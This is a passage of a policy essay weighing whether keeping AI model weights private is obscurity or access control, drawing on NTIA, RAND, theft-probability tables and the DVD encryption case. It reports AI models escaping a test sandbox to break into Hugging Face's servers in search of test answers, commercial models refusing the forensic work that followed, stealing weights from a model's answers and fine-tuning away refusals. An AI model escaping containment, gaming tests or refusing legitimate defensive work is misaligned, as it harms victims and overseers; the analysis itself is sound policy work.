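The 2024 commentary mixes obscurity with other ways of protecting information. It gives three examples of how hidden information gets out: a programmer accidentally posts login credentials in a public code repository, a badly configured server publishes confidential files, and an attacker finds a remote login service that an administrator has moved to an unusual port. Only the moved port is obscurity in the engineers' sense. The other two are failures to protect credentials and to restrict access, and nobody treats such failures as a reason to stop using credentials or access controls.

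The examples do show that secrets leak, and a developer can't recall its weights after a theft. That is a reason to guard the weights better and prepare for a leak. Publishing the weights would make them available to everyone, so the risk of a leak isn't a reason to publish them unless openness has benefits of its own.

### What the experience was with

Secret ciphers have a very poor record. In 2002, Schneier said that cryptographers had found flaws in every secretly developed cryptographic system he could think of, once the system became public. He included two from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Skipjack cipher and the Clipper protocol. If the NSA, one of the world's largest employers of cryptographers, overlooks mistakes that outsiders find, an AI laboratory's staff will probably overlook faults in their models too.

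In those cases, however, the cryptographers received an algorithm, which doesn't let anyone read a message without the key. Someone who receives a model's weights can use the model the same day. The record therefore supports letting outsiders examine a system, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when they examine something a misuser also wants.

Hall and colleagues, who favour more transparency in AI, describe another difference. Engineers can usually publish a security system's design without exposing the private data inside it. A hospital, for example, can publish how it encrypts its records and keep the records private. In a trained model the design and the data are mixed, because the training data shape the weights and people can sometimes recover pieces of the data from them. Hall and colleagues note that publishing the weights instead of the training data still risks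 exposing that data, and they regard this as an open problem that security engineers have not had to face.

They also compare worries about AI misuse with the long debate over encrypted messaging, the anonymity network Tor and other privacy tools, though they call the parallels limited. This comparison fits open weights better than Kerckhoffs's principle does. Supporters of encrypted messaging don't deny that criminals use it too. They defend its release because they think the protection it gives everyone else outweighs that harm, and because a ban would mostly affect people who obey the law. The Center for Data Innovation made a similar argument in 2024, predicting that restrictions on open models would slow innovation and competition without reducing the risks.

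An advocate of open weights can make that argument without mentioning obscurity, but then has to show that the benefits exceed the harm. Messaging encryption mainly keeps other people from reading what its user writes. A capable model can write the program for a break-in or help carry it out, so the answer for encryption doesn't settle the question for models.

### Finding a model's flaws

Outsiders who have the weights can find things that customers can't. They can record the model's internal activations as it answers, retrain it to see which behaviours come back, or test it without a company blocking their account. AISI says that some kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require the weights.

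Researchers who study closed models face more obstacles, which is the best-supported part of the argument. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI products forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. They compare this with the early days of computer security, when companies often threatened people who reported bugs, and they expect AI products to become more robust if developers welcome such research.

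Weights are nevertheless harder to inspect than code. The 2024 commentary's main example is the back door inserted in xz, a widely used program for compressing files. A developer working on other software noticed that the altered version ran slightly slower. Because the program was open, the developer could read its code and find the cause before that version had spread widely. Somebody who notices an odd answer from an open-weight model can't read the weights in that way. They can experiment on the model far more freely than a customer of a closed model could, but they may never find out why it gave the answer.

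Many outside tests can also be done without publishing the weights. A developer can share them with a university or a government institute under a confidentiality agreement, or allow deeper access to the model on its own servers. These arrangements reach fewer people than a public release, and the developer usually chooses who gets access, which is a drawback if it wants to avoid unfavorable findings.

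### Correcting copies that people have already downloaded

Hugging Face's April post divided software repair into four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating the response, and getting the patch to everyone who needs it. It argued that open projects spread this work across a community, while a closed product depends on one company at every stage. For open-weight models, the problem is getting the patch to everyone who needs it.

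Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain way of phrasing a question makes an open-weight model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The developer trains a corrected version and posts it the next week. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes has no reason not to download the new version, but someone who wants to grow the virus will keep the old one, so the correction won't stop the people it was meant to stop.

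Software makers rarely face this problem because a flaw in a program usually endangers the person running it. Users of xz, for example, wanted the back door removed. The fourth claim holds reasonably well for flaws that hurt a model's own users, such as a tendency to write insecure code, but it fails when the user benefits from the flaw and somebody else is harmed.

A company that hosts its model can install a corrected version on its own servers, and every customer then gets it, whether they want it or not. AISI says that once a developer releases the weights, its options for controlling misuse are "lost permanently". It also lists as a benefit of open weights that the provider can't change or discontinue a model people depend on. Both follow from the developer's lack of control over other people's copies.

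Open release might still make later models safer, because a developer can learn from flaws that outsiders found in an earlier one. That benefit has to outweigh any harm people do with the flawed copies in the meantime, which is close to nothing for a model with no dangerous abilities.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

The letter's signatories also had a second benefit in mind, but did not distinguish it from the first. They wrote that open models allow people to discover vulnerabilities and repair them across many teams. These vulnerabilities could be flaws in the model or flaws in other software that people find with the model's help. Finding either would be useful, but only flaws in the model are relevant to whether keeping it secret is safe.

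Open models help people find flaws in other software. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM series, says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company rates over 1,000 of them as high or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai presented its release of GLM-5.3 as a gain for defenders. But the same week, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

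Amodei answered this part of the letter in a reply that Anthropic published. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he rejected the idea that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology. He feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

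The example is persuasive about speed. A software company can write a patch and send it to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. Amodei offered the example as a worry and did not claim that any present model had been shown to do this. He wanted testing before release to settle the question. He was also answering a stronger claim than the letter's signatories had made. They wrote that transparency "can" be more secure and that AI safety "may" depend on wide testing. Neither side had shown who gains more, and the answer is likely to differ between biology and software.

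Even in software, people disagree. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models whose newsletter Interconnects AI signed the July letter, has publicly reconsidered his position. In early autumn he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model known for its skill at hacking, had been available with open weights in April. By his reckoning, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of serious harm. After a surge in newly disclosed critical vulnerabilities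 in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it and no longer felt sure that "fine" was the right word.

Lambert described an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have had to get victims to visit the site, so finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm. Lambert also saw the overstretching of emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, since they were busy with repairs. A rise in disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because it means both that dangerous flaws exist and that somebody reported them.

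### Who could review a model, and who would benefit

Schneier's two conditions for useful publication help to separate these cases. There must be capable reviewers, and allies must be able to learn from the result. His example of a missile-guidance algorithm failed the second condition because it would have been useful mainly to enemies. He illustrated the first with a panic button in an airliner's cockpit. Even if publishing its design would do no damage, he saw no point in it unless a public community of professionals could criticise the design.

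Large language models meet the first condition fairly well. Universities, companies and government institutes employ many people who can test a model, and some of them need the weights to do it. But their methods are newer than those of cryptographers, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a model gives weaker assurance than cryptographers who have tried for years to break a cipher and failed.

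The second condition depends on what the model can do. A model that summarises documents and writes ordinary code has many friendly users and offers an enemy little, so publication looks attractive. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is closer to the missile. Vaccine researchers might well benefit from it, but most could use it through a hosted service, and the people who gain most from their own copy are those the service would refuse.

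A model that is good at finding software flaws falls between these cases. It has many friendly users, since everyone who runs a network has something to defend, and many hostile ones. The missile comparison is too pessimistic here because it assumes that most outsiders who could use the information are enemies.

Schneier was discussing designs, so the conditions apply separately to each thing a developer might publish. If a developer published its training method, safety test results and a description of its safeguards, other laboratories could learn from them and reviewers could criticise them. That would satisfy much of the case for openness without releasing the weights. People who need to run the model themselves would still miss out, and the advocates' favourite example is about them.

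### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI system broke into the company's servers in July 2026. The intruder supplied a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the dataset-processing software, which let the intruder run its own code on one of the company's machines. It collected passwords and other credentials there and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it uses a language model to sort security alerts.

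Its staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading commercial models, which meant submitting large quantities of real attack commands and hostile code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

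*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The intruder was a combination of OpenAI's models, including an unreleased prototype. The models had escaped from an isolated test environment and were looking for the answers to the test.

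Advocates of open weights cited the case in support of their position. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Delangue said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, concluded that the guardrails had impaired defensive security and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform. Hugging Face itself was more restrained, describing the case as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to choose in advance a capable model they can run themselves.

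The case is strong evidence that defenders can suffer when a provider decides what they may ask. During an attack, they may not have time to persuade a company that they are legitimate investigators. A provider could approve security teams in advance. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early use of the company's models to find and fix security flaws. Advance approval would prevent the refusals, but defenders would still have to send stolen credentials to another company during a break-in, and smaller organisations might never be approved.

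But the difficulty had little to do with obscurity. The staff at Hugging Face needed a capable model that would do as they asked. They did not need to know how Opus or Fable worked, and nobody studied GLM-5.2's weights for flaws. Anthropic could have published every detail of both models except the weights, and the safeguards would still have blocked the same requests. It could also have kept everything secret and switched the safeguards off for this one customer.

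One incident also cannot show whether defenders or attackers gain more from open weights. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would handle hostile code without refusing, and criminals like it for the same reason. Three weeks before the break-in became public, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks.

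### Failures that outsiders cannot detect

Two of the letter's claims hold up better against these replies than the slogan about obscurity does. The signatories wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that concentrating advanced AI in a few of them creates single points of failure. Neither claim depends on weights being like a cipher's design or on corrections reaching downloaded copies.

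The break-in illustrates the first claim better than it illustrates anything about obscurity. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI, which could have traced the attack from its records, contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help cancelling some credentials it had found in its own investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that the two companies were dealing with the same incident only after Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials.

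Publishing the prototype's weights would not have prevented this. OpenAI had failed to contain its models and to notice promptly what they were doing, and a public release would have given the most capable of them to everyone. But the incident does weaken the assumption that a closed developer will catch failures nobody else can see. If it doesn't catch them, somebody outside the company needs enough access to check. Amodei's proposal to require safety testing for all sufficiently capable models would provide some of that access without making weights public, though a test before release can't reveal what the models did inside the company a month earlier.

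The danger of depending on a few providers had become clear in June. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, US officials issued an order forbidding it to let any foreign national use that model or Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared service, so it switched both models off for everyone. About 100 leading figures in cybersecurity protested that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (message reproduced in Willison, 2026).

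Any hospital or bank that had built its defences around Fable 5 lost access to it for more than two weeks, through no fault of its own. A second closed provider would have helped, unless the same order or flaw affected both. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, and no government could have switched off the copies that people downloaded. That resilience is a good reason for the world to have some capable open-weight models, and for organisations to keep one ready. It is a much weaker reason for every developer to publish its most capable model, and the letter's signatories had not asked for that.

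## The argument that withholding weights is access control

Developers who keep their best models private usually say they do so to control how the models are used, not to hide how they work. Some of the harm people fear from AI would come from somebody using a capable model, and anyone who has the weights can use the model without limits. A company that hosts the model can refuse, monitor, correct and cut off users, but it permanently loses those powers once it publishes the weights. Withholding the weights therefore lets the company decide who may use the model and for what, which is access control in the ordinary sense.

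This argument requires that the model be dangerous enough for the control to matter and that the company keep the weights secure. It can hold even if outsiders know how the model works.

### What a host can do

OpenAI (2024) made this argument in its comment to NTIA's inquiry into open weights, partly by describing its own past releases. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages and published the full weights only after it had seen no significant misuse. A year later it offered the much more capable GPT-3 only as a hosted service. OpenAI said it did this because it could not predict how people would use the model, and hosting let it adjust access if harmful applications emerged. It also said that selling access helped pay for its research. This commercial motive is a reason to check whether the safety argument holds on its own, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

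OpenAI's best evidence was a case from its own service. Together with Microsoft, it had found and disrupted hackers working for several governments who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could clearly have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI ever seeing them. The case is weaker evidence that the hackers lost anything important, since OpenAI didn't report what they did next, and they may have switched to another model.

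Four months later, NTIA accepted most of OpenAI's description in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA noted that customers of a hosted model also get around its safeguards, but that the host can respond, for instance by screening what they send. It found that the same measures do not work reliably on a model whose weights are public.

NTIA nevertheless recommended no restrictions, because it was unsure how much harm release would add. It counted only what it called marginal risk, meaning the risk an open-weight model adds beyond that of comparable closed models, other technology such as search engines, and the open-weight models people have already downloaded. In July 2024 it judged that no model, open or closed, gave a would-be maker of biological or chemical weapons more help than the internet did. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient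 to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now describes the company's most powerful models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. This is a much stronger statement than any NTIA had to weigh in 2024, though it is a company's assessment of its own product, and nobody has tested it by having such people try. The premise about danger is now plausible for the most capable models, but it remains false for the great majority of models people download.

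NTIA also had to decide whether the government should forbid other people to publish their work, which calls for much stronger evidence than a company needs to withhold its own model. OpenAI saw no conflict between letting others publish weights and withholding its own. It told NTIA that the best American AI industry would include both open-weight and hosted models, and that developers of very expensive models should test them for catastrophic risks however they planned to release them.

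### A release is permanent

*Beyond the Binary* says open-weight models come with "no undo button". A repository such as Hugging Face can delete a file, but people who have downloaded it can still share it. The French company Mistral AI published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so no central operator can take it down. Licences do little to prevent misuse either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

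Publishing a dangerous model is harder to correct than withholding a harmless one, because a developer can release withheld weights later but can't withdraw published ones. This is a reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, provided that waiting does little harm.

Researchers learn about the risks and benefits of open weights mostly by studying models that developers have already released, so NTIA thought a ban on releases would cut off the evidence needed to judge the ban. But this also means that proof that a model should have stayed private may arrive only after everyone has it. NTIA therefore proposed studying closed models first. Open-weight models tend to acquire the same abilities months or years later, so tests on closed models give advance warning. This works only if outsiders can test the closed models, so NTIA wanted audits of them.

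A developer also has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or give the weights only to vetted researchers. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tying each step to evidence that the risks are manageable. But each additional recipient might leak the weights, which would be as irreversible as publishing them.

### Theft and leaks

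*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines how to prevent the theft of weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report concentrates on weights because a thief who has them needs very little else. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but by RAND's estimate running such a model costs less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. The thief also needs the architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights themselves may reveal it.

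RAND sorted defences into five security levels by the attackers they should usually stop. The first level is enough to stop amateurs, and the second is enough to stop professionals looking for easy targets. Only the other three matter for advanced models.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Fewer people with access to the weights, and several layers of defence |
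| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

The limit on how fast data can leave takes advantage of the weights' size. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, fills two terabytes. If the hardware let out at most 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy it, which would give the owner time to notice. A thief who could first shrink the model to a sixteenth of its size, as Brown and colleagues did with a much smaller one, would need less than two weeks. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits, with some considering them extremely useful and others expecting them to fail and to get in the way of legitimate customers.

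In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Brundage is optimistic about securing weights. He points out that hardly anyone needs direct access to them, even among a company's own researchers, who can do nearly all their work by sending the model requests. A company could therefore keep the weights in something like a vault with narrow, closely watched openings. He compares them to the private keys that secure online shopping, which owners routinely keep safe even though the keys would be worth billions to a thief and billions of people rely on them. The comparison holds for restricting access, though such keys are far smaller than weights.

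AI companies do not yet have security that strong. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the same year, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart estimated that most were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few had started on SL4. She said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. These are outsiders' estimates, because the companies don't publish their levels.

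According to AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' plans, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, but gives no details and no way to hold the company to them. Anthropic aims to be highly protected against "most attackers" and says that it cannot guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future ones. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the company's standard as covering criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. This leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically. The post disputes even the narrower claim, noting that corporate spies would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

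Progress is possible but slow. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and was planning to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had put little work into the physical security those environments would need. Its deadline for hardening its systems broadly is July 2027.

A determined state could therefore probably steal the weights of a leading model today. That would be serious, but it would differ from publication, because the government would have good reasons to keep the model to itself and criminals would be no better off. The losses that most resemble publication have come from people to whom developers gave copies. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, then among the most capable models of its kind, to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted the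 weights online for anyone to download. RAND counts this as the only clear case of a leading model leaking irreversibly. It considers a second case arguable. In January 2024 Mistral's head confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a model.

Kerckhoffs objected to secrets that many officers had to carry, and giving researchers their own copies of the weights raises a similar problem. A developer can avoid it by giving approved researchers supervised access on its servers, although they can do less there than with their own copies.

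A break-in at a hosted service is easier to recover from than a theft of weights, because the company can cancel a login. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access the company had given to a contractor, on the day Anthropic announced a limited release to selected organisations. The access control had failed, but the group had reached the model as users and was not reported to have its weights. The essay also warns that a future intruder may be a model already running inside the company, which tries to copy itself out.

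Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap from the public, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. RAND's SL4 measures also include keeping sensitive details of the security system confidential. Neither practice is security through obscurity so long as the protections would still work if attackers knew the details. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with all its full-time employees, so it would be wise to assume that a serious attacker has read it.

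### Recovering weights from a model's answers

An attacker might also try to work out the weights from a hosted model's answers, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did with a small network in 2020. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which Carlini wrote with another team in 2024, showed that an attacker could obtain part of a commercial language model this way too.

The attack targeted the last layer, where a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large table to get a score for each of the tens of thousands of words and word fragments it could produce next. If the list has 1,024 numbers, every score is a combination of those 1,024 numbers. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can therefore work out the length of the list and reconstruct the table up to a change of coordinates.

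The team spent less than $20 in fees to recover the whole table for two of OpenAI's older, smaller models, Ada and Babbage, and confirmed that the models' lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the length of the list in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which ChatGPT was using, and estimated that recovering its table would cost under $2,000.

The price is alarming, but the method recovers only one layer. The layers below it, which do most of the computation, stay hidden, so the attacker does not get a working model. The method also depended on how much the services revealed about the scores, and OpenAI and Google changed their services after the team warned them. Brundage thinks badly designed services will sometimes leak parts of a model but regards this as a solvable technical problem. For now, the method threatens the secrecy of some details of a model much more than control over who can use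 it.

### Distillation

A rival who wants a model's abilities may not need its weights, because the rival can use distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. The rival can then publish the result. Withholding the original weights does not prevent this. The answers customers pay for are also good training material, so, as Brundage says, it seems hard to stop distillation without making the product less useful.

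American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese laboratories. Those figures come from the company's own records. If they are right, somebody was collecting answers systematically, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much anyone's model improved as a result.

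It is hard to establish that one model was distilled from another. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people suspected that it had learned from OpenAI's o1, but Brundage had not seen this conclusively demonstrated. He noted that even if it were true, R1 fell short of OpenAI's best models on various tests. He thinks some attackers will want the real weights because distillation won't be enough for them.

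Distillation may also be getting cheaper. Researchers at the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's service that let them move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers, from one model to another. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that this could have lowered the cost of copying a model's abilities. A host can repair such a flaw and ban suspicious accounts, so it has some control over distillation, though much less than it has over the weights file.

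### Rivals who build their own

Withheld weights can also lose their value without anyone stealing them, if somebody else trains an equally capable model and publishes it. Companies can do little to prevent this by guarding ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that techniques for building better models are spread across code, documents and people's heads rather than kept in a single file, and that an employee can give one away in a short conversation. Brundage expects that protecting most of them would cost too much, which is one reason he concentrates on weights.

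The gap between open-weight and closed models has shrunk since 2024, when Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. There were good reasons then to think the gap would grow. Withers expected that training would soon cost more than many developers could afford, that leading companies would say less about their methods, and that good training data would become scarcer.

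*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index of ability and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. In October it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

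These figures depend heavily on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to ability on unfamiliar problems. Even if the overall lag is three months, it may therefore be longer in the abilities that worry people most.

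The frontier also consists of several models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on one widely used index, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that scored 53. If the index is a fair measure, Moonshot's release of the weights in November gave everyone a model at least as capable overall as those three. Withholding the three models' weights still protected their owners' property, but it no longer prevented anyone from obtaining that general level of ability.

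### Whether theft or a rival comes first

Suppose that a company's weights have a 20 per cent chance of being stolen in any one year, and that the risk is spread evenly over the year. The number is only an illustration. If p is the yearly chance, the chance of a theft within t months is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(t/12).

With p at 0.2, the chance that no one steals the weights within three months is 0.8 to the power of a quarter, or about 0.95, so the chance of theft is about 5 per cent. The table also gives the result for a much more secure company and a much less secure one.

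| Yearly chance of theft | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 16% | 29% | 50% |

Suppose that an equally capable open-weight model appears three months after the closed one. At a 20 per cent yearly risk of theft, there is a 95 per cent chance that the open model is released before anyone steals the closed model's weights. Theft would be more likely to come first only if the yearly risk were above 94 per cent. That threshold falls to 75 per cent with a lag of six months and to 50 per cent with a lag of a year.

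If rivals need three months to catch up, a 20 per cent yearly risk of theft shortens the secret's expected useful life by only two and a half days. If they need twelve months, the reduction is 38 days. On these assumptions, better security does little to prolong a secret that rivals will soon make worthless.

That conclusion would be premature, because the lag is measured from one public release to another and a thief can strike earlier. Companies use their most capable models internally before they release them, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that some versions have no safeguards because staff need such versions for testing. If a model spends three months inside the company before its release, a three-month lag means six months of exposure. Companies also replace their models continually, so although each model may be ahead for only a few months, the thief still has a 20 per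 cent chance of getting one over a year.

Open-weight models that match closed models overall may still lag behind them in particular abilities. If they are six or seven months behind in hacking, that is the relevant lag for someone worried about hacking, and the chance of theft over that time is about 11 or 12 per cent. The lag also depends on whether other developers keep publishing their weights. Withers notes that in 2024 Mistral stopped publishing the weights of its best model and sold access instead. If the leading Chinese laboratories did the same, a secret that now lasts three months could last for years, and theft would become the main threat to it.

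### Whether a few months are worth having

OpenAI told NTIA in 2024 that the abilities of the best models "will eventually proliferate widely". It compared a period of restricted access to responsible disclosure, in which a researcher keeps a software flaw secret until the maker has had time to fix it. While access was restricted, a developer could warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, or give them the model so they could find their own weak points.

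The comparison with security flaws supports withholding weights temporarily, since even critics of security through obscurity accept keeping a flaw secret for a time. But a researcher who reports a flaw knows what has to be repaired and can tell when the repair is ready. Nobody has a list of everything a new model could help someone attack, so a company that promises to withhold the weights until the world is prepared has no obvious date for releasing them.

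Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it. Let D be its length in months, h the monthly harm that public weights would do, b the monthly benefit that only public weights can bring, and R the later harm that people prevent by preparing during the delay. Withholding does more good than harm if

D × h + R > D × b.

For a model with no dangerous abilities, h and R are close to zero, so the delay leaves the public worse off, whatever the company gains. For a dangerous model, R may matter more than h. If defenders do nothing during the three months, the delay only postpones the harm.

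Software can improve a lot in three months if users receive the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped. The worst time for a delay to end may be after developers have written fixes but before users have installed them.

A delay helps less in biology because, as Amodei's example implies, three months is too short to produce a vaccine. It might be long enough to start other measures, though. OpenAI suggested that companies that make DNA to order should screen requests better for dangerous sequences. Better screening would still help after the secrecy ended, whoever ended it.

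Governments need longer than either. NTIA called the time between a new ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one the "policymaking runway", because restrictions on release work best before anyone has released the ability. President Biden ordered NTIA's study in October 2023, and the agency published it in July 2024. The study took nine months, three times Raschka's estimate of the present lag, and produced only recommendations.

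People who favour open weights can reply that all this proves their point. If the abilities will spread anyway, they say, society should focus on withstanding misuse, and law-abiding people will need capable models of their own to do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, adds a reason that has little to do with security. The owner of a hosted model can change the rules for using it. Alexander thinks that if AI becomes central to everyone's life, open weights could make the difference between being free yeomen and being corporate serfs. A control that stops a bomb-maker also gives the company a say over how everyone else uses the model, and the better the control works, the more they depend on the company's judgement. This drawback of access control remains even when the security is perfect, and it belongs in b.

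Alexander is neutral about open weights and doubts they can last. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their makers time to warn people and prepare. He argues against banning open weights in advance. He predicts that criminals will use them for hacking and cause billions of dollars in damage, and that governments will then act, because they usually act only after a disaster. He thinks bioterrorism would probably follow the same course, because most people who attempt it are bad at it, and AI will make them slightly better before it makes them much better. He admits that attacks may be so rare, and progress so fast, that no small disaster comes before a large one.

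His argument may be right about politics, but releasing a model is permanent. A ban passed after the first serious attack would stop new releases, but it would not remove the attackers' model from anyone's computer. Waiting is safe only if the models released by then can do limited damage. Developers therefore have a reason to be careful about the most dangerous abilities now, whether or not a law requires it.

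Developers can also limit misuse by reducing a model's dangerous abilities before they publish its weights. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured how well that model could write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced the ability before release. Users can still run the model themselves, and it is less useful to criminals unless someone with the weights can train the missing skill back in.

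## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

Moonshot had to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release because it could not change downloaded copies afterwards. A published model includes only the safeguards its developer trained into the weights, and anyone who downloads the model can change those safeguards.

The comparison with cryptography fails here because a developer that publishes its model's weights keeps no equivalent of a secret key. The disclosure test lets a defender keep one named secret, which for a bank using AES, a published cipher, is the key. The weights that make a model decline a request are in the same file as the weights that let it write good French, and anyone who has the file can alter any of them.

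Trained refusals do not survive the release of weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered all 21 open-weight models they tried so that the models complied with harmful requests and stayed useful, and most added defences failed to prevent it. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but does not remove it. To survive release, a safeguard must either make the dangerous ability much harder to unlock or ensure that the model lacks it.

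### Locked discs sold with their keys

Film studios faced a similar problem with DVDs, which Pavlovic cites as a case where the owners of a key could only hide it. The studios' Content Scramble System, introduced in 1996, encrypted each film and stored the film's key on the disc in encrypted form. Each licensed manufacturer received a player key and built it into its machines, which used it to decrypt the keys on the disc and then the film. A customer with a disc and a player therefore had the encrypted film and everything needed to decrypt it.

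In 1999 programmers extracted a player key from software whose maker had hidden it badly, and published DeCSS, a program that decrypted discs on an ordinary computer. The system's designers had planned for a leaked player key. They could leave it out of future discs, which would then not play on machines that used it. But the key would still decrypt discs already sold, and the keys were only 40 bits long. At the trillion guesses a second of the earlier example, an attacker could try all 1.1 trillion of them in about a second, and analysts soon found shortcuts that made the search easier. A stronger cipher would have prevented the guessing but not the extraction, because a player needs the key to play a film.

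The developer of an open-weight model is worse off than the studios were. The studios could change the keys on the next year's discs, and they wanted to prevent only copying, which a player doesn't need to do to play a disc. A model's developer wants to prevent some of the model's answers, but the customer's computer produces those in the same way as all the others.

### Programs that conceal how they work

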